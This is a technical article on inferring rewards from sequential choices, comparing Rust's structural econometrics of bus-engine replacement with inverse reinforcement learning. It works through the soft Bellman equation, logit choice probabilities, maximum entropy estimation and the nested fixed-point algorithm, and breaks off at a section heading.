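# Inferring rewards from human choices over time: structural econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning

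## Two traditions of inferring goals from choices

Dynamic discrete choice estimation and inverse reinforcement learning are methods for inferring what a person was trying to achieve from a record of their decisions over time. Economists developed the first and machine-learning researchers the second. In both, the analyst assumes that the person considered the future when choosing, and looks for rewards that would make the recorded decisions sensible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) lists some typical cases: workers choosing between job offers, physicians weighing a treatment's risks against its benefits, and expert pilots flying a helicopter. The analyst does not observe the reward in any of these cases.

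Every month, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company decides whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. His records show each bus's mileage and what he decided. If engines become more expensive, how many will he replace?

A curve fitted to the share of engines replaced at each mileage can't predict the effect of a change in engine price, because it doesn't include the price. Adding the price helps only if it varied during the years of the record. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, faced this problem when studying Harold Zurcher, a superintendent in Madison, Wisconsin. Replacement costs had varied so little that many different demand curves would have fitted the data equally well. An analyst can instead infer from Zurcher's choices how he weighed the cost of running an old engine against the cost of replacing it, then solve his decision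 problem again at a higher price.

### The decision problem

Both traditions write such a problem as a *Markov decision process*. The *state* s is whatever bears on the decision at a given moment, here the engine's mileage. The *action* a is what the decision-maker does, here keep or replace the engine. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the model assigns to taking that action in that state; the superintendent's rewards are negative because they are costs. The *transition probabilities* p(s′ | s, a) are the chances of each next state s′, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, is the weight the decision-maker gives to the next period relative to this one. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

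The *value* V(s) of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the decision-maker can expect from that state onwards under the best policy. Richard Bellman's equation, from the 1950s, defines it recursively:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of being in a state equals the reward from the best action now plus the discounted average value of the states to which that action may lead, and "best" refers to the two together. The expression in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. Because β is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. One can reach it from any starting guess by feeding the guess into the right-hand side again and again, since each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor β.

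In an example with invented numbers, an engine is either fresh or worn. A fresh engine costs 1 a month to run and a worn one costs 4. Replacing a worn engine costs 5, plus 1 to run the fresh engine that month. A fresh engine has an even chance of being worn by the next month, a worn one stays worn unless it is replaced, and β is 0.9.

If the superintendent never replaces an engine, a worn one costs him 4 a month forever, and its value is −4/(1 − 0.9) = −40. If he replaces every worn engine, the worn state is worth 5 less than the fresh one, and the fresh one satisfies V(fresh) = −1 + 0.9 × [½ V(fresh) + ½ (V(fresh) − 5)]. That gives −32.5 for a fresh engine and −37.5 for a worn one, so replacing is the better policy. But it costs more in the month he does it, so a superintendent who cared only about the current month would never replace an engine.

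Suppose the price of a replacement rises from 5 to 6. By the same calculation, the worn state is now worth −43 if he always replaces and −40 if he never does, so he stops replacing worn engines. An analyst who had noted only that he replaces worn engines would have predicted no change.

The example derives behaviour from rewards. Operations researchers had long approached maintenance problems the same way, assuming the costs and deriving the best replacement rule. Rust described his paper as solving the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the observed states and replacements.

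### From values to choice probabilities

One difficulty in inferring rewards from choices is that Bellman's equation normally yields one best action for each state, whereas people who appear to be in the same state do different things. Economists already had a way of handling this for one-off choices, the *random utility model*, which Daniel McFadden worked out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Each option j has a systematic value v(j), which depends on things the analyst can measure, and a *taste shock* ε(j), which the chooser sees and the analyst does not. The chooser takes the option with the largest total. Suppose the superintendent is buying brake pads from one of two suppliers, a choice that has no effect on next month. The analyst knows the prices and delivery times, which enter v(j), but not that one of the salesmen was rude on the telephone that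 morning, which enters ε(j).

From the analyst's side the purchase is a matter of probability, and the probability depends on how the shocks are distributed. The convenient assumption is that they are independent draws from a *Gumbel distribution* (also called type 1 extreme value), a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. With σ for the scale of the shocks, the probability of choosing option 1 is then

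P(1) = exp(v(1)/σ) / [ exp(v(1)/σ) + exp(v(2)/σ) ]

which econometricians call the logit formula and machine-learning researchers the softmax.

The proof is short. Leaving aside a constant common to both options, the probability that option j's total falls below x is exp(−exp(−(x − v(j))/σ)). Option 1 is chosen when its total exceeds option 2's, so P(1) is the density of option 1's total at x times the probability that option 2's total is below x, integrated over all x. Let S = exp(v(1)/σ) + exp(v(2)/σ) and u = exp(−x/σ). Changing the variable from x to u turns P(1) into exp(v(1)/σ) times the integral of exp(−Su) from zero to infinity. That integral equals 1/S, so P(1) = exp(v(1)/σ)/S. Kang proves the same result for any number of options.

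If the first supplier has a systematic value of 2, the second has a value of 1, and σ is 1, the superintendent buys from the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. Halving σ raises that to 88 per cent, and doubling it lowers it to 62 per cent. As σ approaches zero, the probability approaches 100 per cent. Only the difference between the two values matters, so values of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities.

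Rust extended McFadden's model to repeated decisions. Under his assumptions about the shocks, the logit formula still holds if each action's value includes both its immediate reward and the discounted value of the future it leads to. The recursion for those future values is now called the soft Bellman equation. McFadden's model is the special case in which present actions do not affect future states, so ignoring the future is optimal.

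### Structural and reduced-form models

Economists call a model of this kind *structural*. By Rust's criteria, a model is structural if the analyst specifies the reward and the transition probabilities, rather than the behaviour itself, and then solves the decision problem to derive the probability of the observed choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) say that structural parameters describe people's preferences and their beliefs about the constraints they face. A *reduced-form* model only summarises how choices vary with circumstances.

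Machine learning has the same division under other names. In *imitation learning*, or behavioural cloning, a program learns from pairs of states and actions to do what the demonstrator did, without assuming that the demonstrator acted well. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind the actions. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare imitation learning to reduced-form econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning to structural econometrics.

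Two models can have the same mathematical form even if only one is structural. A logit curve fitted to replacements and mileage is structural when its coefficients come from a reward and a solved decision problem. An analyst can also fit the curve with no decision problem in mind, and McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that researchers could use, or misuse, the formula without its basis in the theory of choice.

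The argument for inferring goals is older than either method. Rawat and Rust trace structural econometrics to work in the 1940s at the Cowles Foundation, a centre for mathematical economics. Jacob Marschak, who directed research there, reasoned that someone who expects conditions to stay the same can forecast well from past regularities, and needs to know the structure that produces them only when conditions are about to change. In 1976 Robert Lucas used this argument to criticize the models that governments were using to choose between policies. People adapt their decision rules to the taxes and regulations they face, so a new tax changes the regularities on which the government based its forecast. In the engine example, the rule "replace when worn" depended on both the superintendent's running costs and a price of 5, and it no longer held at a price of 6.

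The argument holds only if the reward stays the same when circumstances change. If the more expensive engines had also made the superintendent more tolerant of breakdowns, his old running costs would have been a poor guide. A structural model also requires the assumption that people choose rationally, which a reduced-form model can do without. Rawat and Rust accept that a reduced-form model can predict some of the effects of changing a tax or price that has varied enough in the past. But they argue that it cannot show whether people are better or worse off as a result, since that calculation requires people's preferences.

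The two vocabularies match as follows.

| Meaning | Econometrics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What an action yields in a state | Utility, flow payoff | Reward |
| Probability of each action in each state | Conditional choice probabilities | Policy |
| Reward now plus discounted value later | Choice-specific value function | Q-function |
| Formula turning values into probabilities | Multinomial logit | Softmax |
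| Record of behaviour | Panel data | Demonstrations, trajectories |
| Describing behaviour without a reward | Reduced-form model | Imitation learning, behavioural cloning |
| Inferring the reward | Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Predicting behaviour in changed conditions | Counterfactual | Transfer to a new environment |

The words "policy" and "agent" mislead people who move between economics and machine learning. To an economist, a "policy" is a tax, a subsidy or a regulation. Below, the word always means a decision rule, and government interventions are called "public measures". An "agent" in economics is the person under study, while in machine learning it is usually the system being trained.

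### Origins and aims

The economic tradition began with several papers in the 1980s. Aguirregabiria and Mira name four as seminal: Kenneth Wolpin's on fertility and child mortality (1984), Robert Miller's on occupational choice (1984), Ariel Pakes's on patent renewal (1986), and Rust's on bus engines. In each, a person or firm chooses repeatedly from a short list of options, and each choice affects the situation in which later choices are made.

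Machine-learning researchers arrived at the problem independently, more than a decade later. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to find out what reward a person or animal is pursuing, and to give an artificial agent a reward from which it could learn a skill. Control theorists had an even earlier version of the problem. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear control system is optimal for some objective.

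The second use has dominated since. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward that the programmer has written down. This reward is easy to write for chess, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so it may be simpler to infer the reward from good examples. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The inferred reward reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes chosen using it scored 16 to 24 per cent better than the earlier ones on the project's measure of route quality.

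Economists infer rewards for a different purpose, which is to predict what would happen under other conditions, mostly other public policies. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020), in *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, call such counterfactual prediction the key goal of their field. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world and has seldom changed the rate, so its history is little help in predicting the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to simulate the market under other taxes. Rawat and Rust report the group's finding that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Other researchers have used retirement models to simulate a three-year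 delay in pension benefits.

The difference in purpose affects what counts as success. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. This is a very good result for someone building a helicopter autopilot, but an economist could not accept it as easily, because a wrong reward that reproduces today's behaviour perfectly may still give the wrong answer about the tax.

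## The shared model and its explanations of random-looking choice

Bellman's equation alone can't explain why choices vary within a state, a problem that Rawat and Rust call *statistical degeneracy*. Rust encountered this problem with his first model of Zurcher's decisions, in which the state was just the engine's mileage. The best policy in that model is to replace every engine once its mileage reaches a fixed threshold. In the Madison records, the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000, which no single threshold can explain.

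To account for choices the model didn't predict, analysts usually solved it and then added a random error to its answer. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because it assumes that the superintendent, Zurcher, optimizes but also departs from the optimum at random, without having planned for those departures. Rust instead put the randomness inside the decision problem, as part of the state. Zurcher knew things about each engine that the odometer doesn't show, so some of his choices look like errors to an analyst who can't observe them.

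### Rust's assumptions

The full state is now a pair (s, ε), where ε contains one taste shock for each action. The decision-maker sees both, but the analyst sees only s. Each pair still has one best action, but finding it would be impractical if the shocks could affect everything else in the problem, so Rust restricted them in three ways.

The shocks are *additive*, so the reward for taking action a is r(s, a) + ε(a). A shock can make replacing an engine more or less attractive this month, but it can't change how much an extra thousand miles adds to the running cost.

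They also satisfy *conditional independence*, which means that the transition probabilities split into two factors:

p(s′, ε′ | s, ε, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × g(ε′ | s′)

Here g is the distribution of the shocks. This month's shocks can affect next month's state only through the action taken, and next month's shocks are new draws that don't depend on this month's. A mechanic being off sick for a few days fits this assumption, but a hidden crack in the engine block doesn't, because it will still be there next month. Rust admitted that the assumption is strong.

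Lastly, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and a common scale σ.

### The soft Bellman equation

Let V(s) now stand for the value of a state averaged over the shocks, before the decision-maker has seen them. The value of an action, leaving out its current shock, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Q depends only on s and a because of conditional independence. The decision-maker sees the shocks and then takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a), so V(s) is the average of this maximum over the shocks.

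The Gumbel distribution makes this average easy to compute. Write γ for Euler's constant, about 0.577, which appears because the mean is zero. The probability that Q(s, a) + ε(a) falls below some number x is

exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a))/σ − γ))

The largest total falls below x only if all the totals do. Since the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply and their exponents add, which gives

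exp(−S × exp(−x/σ − γ)), where S = Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

and the sum runs over the actions. Writing S as exp((σ log S)/σ), with natural logarithms, shows that this is the original Gumbel distribution moved to the right by σ log S. A single shock has mean zero, so the largest total has mean σ log S:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Economists call this expression the *log-sum*. Replacing Q by its definition gives the soft Bellman equation:

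V(s) = σ log Σ exp( [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] / σ )

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The equation is called "soft" because the log-sum is a smoothed version of the maximum in Bellman's original equation. With n actions, the log-sum lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus σ log n, and it approaches the largest Q as σ approaches zero. Kang also proves that if no Q changes by more than some amount, the log-sum doesn't either. The soft equation therefore has exactly one solution, like Bellman's original, and repeated substitution finds it.

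The choice probabilities need no new proof. Given Q, the decision-maker faces the same problem as the superintendent choosing between suppliers of brake pads, with Q in place of the systematic values, so

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / σ )

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Shocks with a mean other than zero would add the same constant to every Q and leave these probabilities unchanged.

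### A worked example

Suppose that a machine is either good or worn. If its owner keeps it, she has a worn machine next period, and if she replaces it she has a good one. Keeping costs 0 when the machine is good and 2.20 when it is worn. Replacing costs 3.65 in either state. The discount factor β is 0.9 and σ is 1. (A small rounding error in a cost can grow tenfold in the values when β is 0.9, so the calculations use the more exact costs 2.197 and 3.646.)

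If we start with a guess of zero for both of the owner's values and substitute repeatedly, they settle at −13.43 for a good machine and −15.04 for a worn one, to within 0.005 after 80 rounds. Readers can check these values by putting them into the right-hand side of the equation.

| | Q if she keeps | Q if she replaces | Log-sum | Probability of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 + 0.9 × (−15.04) = −13.54 | −3.646 + 0.9 × (−13.43) = −15.73 | −13.43 | 10% |
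| Worn | −2.197 + 0.9 × (−15.04) = −15.73 | −3.646 + 0.9 × (−13.43) = −15.73 | −15.04 | 50% |

For a good machine, keeping is better by 2.20, so she replaces it with probability 1/(1 + exp(2.20)), or 10 per cent. The log-sum is −13.54 + log(1 + exp(−2.20)), or −13.43, which is the value we started with. For a worn machine, the two actions tie, so she replaces it half the time. The log-sum is the tied value plus log 2, or 0.69, which gives −15.04, again the starting value.

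Without shocks, the same owner would keep every good machine and replace every worn one, and the values would be −17.27 and −19.19. The soft values are higher because an owner who sees the shocks can choose whichever action the shocks make better at the time.

### The same formulas from entropy

Machine-learning researchers reached these equations by changing the objective and leaving the state alone. The *entropy* of a policy in state s is

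H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

It measures how unpredictable the action is. It is zero when one action is certain, and reaches its maximum of log n when all n actions are equally likely. Suppose that there are no taste shocks, and that the decision-maker maximizes the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + σH(π(s)). In each state she chooses probabilities q(a), which must add up to 1, to make

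Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − σ Σ q(a) log q(a)

as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero gives

Q(s, a) − σ log q(a) − σ − η = 0

where η is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. Since σ and η are the same for every action, q(a) must be proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is the softmax formula again.

Under these probabilities, Q(s, a) − σ log q(a) equals σ log S for every action. The objective averages that quantity over the actions, so its maximum, V(s), is also σ log S. This is the same log-sum as before, so V satisfies the same soft Bellman equation. Because that equation has only one solution, the two models agree on every value and every choice probability. Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish between them.

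The match arises because the entropy term equals what the person gains, on average, by responding to the shocks. In Rust's model, the shock attached to an action averages −σ log π(a | s) on the occasions when the person chooses it. This average is higher for rarer actions, because someone who seldom takes an action takes it only when the shock strongly favours it. For example, the owner of a good machine replaces it 10 per cent of the time, and the shock in favour of replacing then averages 2.30. When she keeps the machine, the shock in favour of keeping averages only 0.11. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, equals the entropy of a 90–10 split, about 0.33.

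### Why choices vary

The model's equations don't determine why people's choices vary. Of five explanations in the literature, three imply the same choice probabilities: the decision-maker responds to shocks that only they see, the analyst uses maximum entropy to infer behavior, or the decision-maker values entropy itself. The other two, that people make mistakes and that attention takes effort, generally imply different probabilities.

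In Rust's account, nobody behaves randomly. An owner who replaced a good machine had a reason, perhaps a dealer's discount that week, and an analyst who knew all her reasons could have predicted the replacement.

Brian Ziebart's account, published in 2008 and 2010, is about what the analyst can justifiably conclude from demonstrations. Many policies may match the demonstrator's average totals for features such as distance driven. Ziebart chose the one with the most entropy because it assumes the least beyond what the data require, a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), derive the softmax policy and the soft Bellman recursion by maximizing entropy subject to matching those averages. The multipliers on the constraints are the weights of the features in the reward. Sanghvi,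 Usami and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021), proved that Ziebart's method and Rust's estimator are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

The equivalence holds only with the right kind of entropy. Ziebart maximized the entropy of whole trajectories in 2008, which includes the randomness of the transitions. An action with unpredictable consequences then scores well for that reason alone, so the method is biased towards risk. *Causal* entropy, which he used in 2010, counts only the randomness in the choices. The two measures coincide when each action has only one possible outcome.

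Some researchers include entropy in the decision-maker's objective. This makes sense for a program that learns by trial and error, because if it always took the action that currently looked best, it might never discover a better one. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues added an entropy term in 2017 so that their program would keep trying every action. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that the soft value of a state then includes the entropy still to come. Including entropy in the objective is much less plausible for people. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care how unpredictable her policy is, beyond the rewards it brings her.

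An experimenter with enough control could in principle tell an owner who values entropy from one who responds to shocks by giving her the same choice twice, with the same machine, the same dealer, the same discount and everything else unchanged. An owner who responds to shocks will make the same choice both times, while one who likes to randomize may not. Ordinary records don't contain such repeated choices.

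#### Mistakes

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* in 2007. Their method starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it with each observed action. To calculate an action's probability under a given reward, they use the softmax formula, but with Q from the ordinary Bellman equation. The decision-maker works out the best plan assuming she will follow it perfectly, but then makes occasional mistakes. The more expected reward a mistake would lose, the less likely she is to make it.

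For a one-off choice, the mistakes model gives the same probabilities as Rust's model. For repeated choices the two differ, because the ordinary value of a state leaves out the log-sum's extra amount, which varies between states. With the machine's costs unchanged, the mistakes model implies that the owner replaces 13 per cent of good machines and 57 per cent of worn ones, compared with 10 and 50 per cent in Rust's model. An analyst who fitted the mistakes model to replacement rates of 10 and 50 per cent would estimate the replacement cost at 4.17 instead of 3.65.

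Rawat and Rust call the soft value the internally consistent one, and Rust's objection to adding errors to a finished plan applies here too. But people may well plan as if they will never make mistakes, and the mistakes model better describes people who plan this way. An owner who foresaw her own mistakes and gained nothing from them would behave in a third way. She would plan using the average of Q under her actual choice probabilities, without an entropy term, and would replace about 12 per cent of good machines and 55 per cent of worn ones.

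The choice of value also affects predictions about routes. Suppose two roads to a town give a driver the same total reward. One has no turnings, and the other splits halfway into two equally good lanes. Under the mistakes model, the driver takes each road half the time, so each lane gets a quarter of the traffic. Under the soft value, ignoring discounting, the road that splits is worth σ log 2 more because it offers a further choice. Each of the three routes then gets a third of the traffic. The mistakes model therefore gives extra probability to routes with fewer branches, which Rawat and Rust call label bias and treat as a flaw. It is a flaw if the lanes are different options, but if they run side by side and drivers barely distinguish them, an even split between the two roads is the better prediction.

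#### Costly attention

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay proposed in 2015 that people choose unpredictably because finding out which option is best takes effort. In their model, a person starts with beliefs about what the options may be worth and decides how much to learn before choosing. The cost of learning is λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty, which the model measures by entropy. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, restate the result. When the options turn out to be worth v(1), v(2) and so on, the probability of choosing option j is

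P(j) = P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ) / Σ P⁰(k) exp(v(k)/λ)

where the sum runs over all options k. P⁰(j) is the probability of choosing option j averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible.

Rawat and Rust describe these probabilities as having the softmax form, but the formula reduces to the plain softmax only when the average probabilities P⁰ are equal and cancel. Suppose λ is 1 and the superintendent believes that in 36 per cent of months the first of his two brake-pad suppliers is better by 1, and that in the rest the second is better by 1. The formula then implies that he buys from the first supplier 20 per cent of the time on average, and only about 40 per cent of the time in the months when it is better. The plain softmax would give 73 per cent in those months. If he believed that the first supplier was better in only a quarter of months, he wouldn't bother to check and would never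 buy from it, which the plain softmax rules out because its probabilities are never zero.

The model also covers only a single choice. Rawat and Rust note that extending it to a sequence of choices would require including the person's changing beliefs in the state, because what she learns when making one choice is still useful for later ones.

### What the Gumbel assumption costs

Dividing one softmax probability by another gives

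π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / σ )

No third action appears on the right-hand side, so for given values of Q, the odds between two actions don't depend on which other actions are available. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The standard example shows why this can be wrong. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. She should still drive half the time and divide her bus journeys between the two colours. But the softmax formula keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and it gives the blue bus the same probability as the red one. It therefore predicts that she will use each of the three for a third of her journeys, so her driving falls from half to a third.

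This happens because shocks are assumed to be independent across actions. Rain or a long walk to the stop affects both buses equally, so the two should share nearly all of their shock. The formula instead gives each bus its own draw, so the commuter appears to have two separate chances of finding a bus attractive.

In a dynamic model the error also affects the values. If a second dealer starts selling the same replacement machine at the same price, and the owner doesn't care which dealer she uses, she should still replace 10 per cent of good machines and 50 per cent of worn ones. But with three actions and three independent shocks, the soft Bellman equation raises those figures to 15 and 62 per cent. The odds of keeping a worn machine rather than buying from the original dealer also rise, from 1 to about 1.2, because the extra option adds most to the value of having a worn machine, when she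 is most likely to use it, and keeping a machine leads to a worn one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore holds only while Q is fixed, and in a dynamic model a new option usually changes Q.

An analyst who notices the duplication can treat the two dealers as one option. Partly similar options are harder to handle. Shocks from a multivariate normal distribution can be correlated across actions, but then the log-sum and the choice probabilities have no formula, so the analyst has to approximate both numerically.

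Shocks that persist over time cause a different problem, because they violate conditional independence. For example, the superintendent knows that the engine with the hidden crack will be as bad next month, so the value of keeping it depends on the shock as well as the mileage. *Nested Fixed Point*, a teaching workbook on Rust's model, explains that the shock would then have to become part of the state. The analyst would have to solve for a value at every combination of mileage and shock, and the log-sum formula would no longer remove the shocks from the problem.

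Persistent shocks would also link one month's decision to the next. Caltech's *Lecture notes* on Rust's paper point out that, under conditional independence, decisions in different months are independent once the analyst knows the mileage. The probability of a bus's whole history is then the product of monthly terms. If a hidden fault persists, last month's decision to keep the engine is evidence that the engine was sound, and the analyst has to average over every possible history of the fault.

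Ignoring the persistence can bias the inferred reward. Engines with hidden faults tend to leave the fleet early, so those that reach 300,000 miles are unusually sound. An analyst who assumed new shocks each month would see few replacements at high mileage and conclude that mileage adds less to running costs than it does.

Some methods relax these assumptions. In 2009, Susumu Imai and colleagues and, separately, Andriy Norets showed how to simulate the unseen shocks along with the unknown parameters, which allows shocks that persist or follow other distributions. Gregor Reich's 2018 method calculates the probability of a history with persistent shocks step by step. Rawat and Rust still consider methods like Reich's burdensome for estimation, which has to repeat the calculation for many candidate rewards.

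## Estimating rewards by solving the decision problem repeatedly

An analyst can estimate a reward by guessing it, solving the decision problem that the guess implies, comparing the predicted choices with the recorded ones, and revising the guess. In both Rust's estimator and Ziebart's, an outer loop searches over rewards, and an inner loop solves for the policy under each candidate reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira explain that the inner loop is hard to avoid because any measure of how well a candidate fits the data depends on what the person would do if that candidate were right. Predicting what she would do requires solving her decision problem, at least approximately.

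### The nested fixed-point algorithm

Rust called his procedure the *nested fixed-point algorithm*. The fixed point is the solution to the soft Bellman equation, and "nested" means that the algorithm finds it inside a wider search. The analyst writes the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters θ, then looks for the θ that makes the record most probable. Under conditional independence, the probability of one record, called the *likelihood*, is the product over all periods t of

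π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the first factor depends on the reward, so the work divides as follows.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from how often each state follows each state and action. This needs no decision problem.
2. Choose a trial value of θ.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that θ, which gives Q and V.
4. Turn Q into choice probabilities with the softmax formula.
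5. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the actions that the person actually took.
6. Change θ in the direction that raises this sum and return to step 3. Stop when no change raises it.

Suppose the machine owner from the previous section has a record of 100 months with a good machine and 100 with a worn one. She replaced the machine in 10 of the months when it was good and 50 of the months when it was worn. Suppose also that the analyst already knows a worn machine costs 2.20 to run, which leaves only one parameter to search for.

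| Trial replacement cost | Predicted replacements, good | Predicted replacements, worn | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 15% | 61% | −105.6 |
| 4.00 | 8% | 43% | −103.0 |
| 3.65 | 10% | 50% | −101.8 |

At a cost of 3.00 the model predicts too many replacements, and at 4.00 too few. The search ends at 3.65, the cost used to construct the example. Each row required solving the owner's problem again.

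The speed of the procedure depends on how the analyst carries out step 3. Repeated substitution is simple, but with β at 0.9999 it can take about 23,000 rounds to reduce the error tenfold. Rust instead used Newton's method, which replaces the equation with a linear approximation, solves that exactly, and repeats. For the bus problem, two Newton steps brought the error below 10⁻¹⁶. The method also yields the derivatives that the outer loop needs to calculate which way to move θ. On an IBM personal computer, each solution took about a minute, and each full evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes.

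### The bus-engine study

Harold Zurcher gave Rust the maintenance records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest, which he divided into four groups by make and age. Their records contain 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements.

Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses (groups 1 to 3) some 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the 1975 buses (group 4), even though a replacement cost about $9,500 in the newer buses and about $7,500 in the 1975 buses. If he was weighing costs sensibly, the running costs of the newer buses must have risen faster with mileage than those of the 1975 buses.

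Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus stayed in its interval or moved up by one or two, and he estimated the probability of each from the odometer readings. The reward for keeping an engine was minus its running cost, which rose with mileage. He could set this cost to zero for a new engine because only differences in cost affect choices. The reward for replacing an engine was minus the replacement cost. He also fixed σ at 1, so the estimates are in units of σ and can be converted into dollars using the actual price of a replacement.

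Rust tried several shapes for the running-cost curve, including straight, bent and S-shaped ones, and could not reject any that he managed to estimate. He preferred the straight line and the square root because they were simple and fitted what he knew about maintenance. The results below use the straight line, with β at 0.9999. Standard errors are in brackets, and the dollar figures are calculated from Rust's estimates and prices.

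| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, in units of σ | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in units of σ | 0.0048 (0.0018) | 0.0023 (0.0006) |
| Actual replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |

The running costs of the newer buses rose more than twice as fast as those of the older ones. At 200,000 miles, one of their engines cost about $156 a month more to run than a new one. Converted to dollars in the same way, each taste shock has a standard deviation of about $1,000, several times that difference. So in the model, taste shocks account for much of the timing of a replacement.

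#### Was Zurcher looking ahead?

Rust also estimated the model with β at zero, which describes a superintendent who considers only the current month. The forward-looking version fitted better. If Zurcher were short-sighted, the probability of so large a difference in fit arising by chance would be 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Combining all four groups lowers the probability to about 0.00035 (Rust's table has 0.0035, apparently a misprint, since the test statistic implies the smaller number). But another of his tests firmly rejected combining the groups, so it is safer to rely on the separate results, which are only moderately strong evidence that Zurcher looked ahead.

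The dollar figures are better evidence for foresight. A short-sighted superintendent would pay $9,499 for a new engine only if the old one was costing him a comparable amount that month. The short-sighted model can therefore explain the engine replacements on the newer buses only if monthly running costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. At that rate, an engine with 200,000 miles would cost about $5,000 a month more to run than a new one, which is hard to believe of a bus still in service.

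Some of the model's other assumptions fit the data less well. The model treats each month's mileage as independent of the last, but Rust found that a bus that had covered many miles in one month tended to do so in the next. He no longer saw this dependence after grouping the mileage into intervals, so he kept the assumption. The company also moved older buses to lighter routes, which reduces engine wear, but the model leaves out this decision.

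#### The demand for engines

Rust finally used the estimated reward to derive the demand curve for replacement engines, which was his original goal. An analyst can solve the decision problem again at any engine price, work out how often Zurcher would replace an engine at each mileage, and add up the expected replacements across the fleet.

The machine owner example shows why the forecast depends on whether the model assumes people look ahead. At her present replacement rates, a large fleet would eventually replace 36 of every 100 machines each period. A forward-looking model with a replacement cost of 3.65 and a short-sighted model with a cost of 2.20 both fit these rates exactly, so her record gives no reason to prefer either one. If the price of a replacement rises by half, the forward-looking model predicts that replacements will fall to 16 in every 100, while the short-sighted model predicts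 21.

### Maximum causal entropy estimation

Ziebart's method maximizes causal entropy subject to matching the demonstrator's feature totals, and the result is a softmax policy. The reward is r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a), with σ equal to 1, where f(s, a) lists the features, such as miles of motorway or left turns, that action a produces in state s. The observed feature totals are the sums of βᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) over each record, averaged over all records. Rawat and Rust explain that the algorithm finds the weights θ by repeating three steps.

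The *backward pass* solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and computes the policy π. It is called "backward" because, when the problem has a last period, the solution starts at that period and works back to the present.

The *forward pass* predicts where that policy leads. Let D₀(s) be the share of records that begin in state s. The shares for later periods follow from

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

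where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. Multiplying these shares by the action probabilities and the features, then discounting and adding, gives the predicted feature totals.

The *update* compares the two sets of totals:

θ ← θ + α × (observed totals − predicted totals)

where α is a small step size. If the policy makes more left turns than the drivers did, the weight on left turns falls. The algorithm stops when the totals match.

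#### Why matching totals maximizes the likelihood

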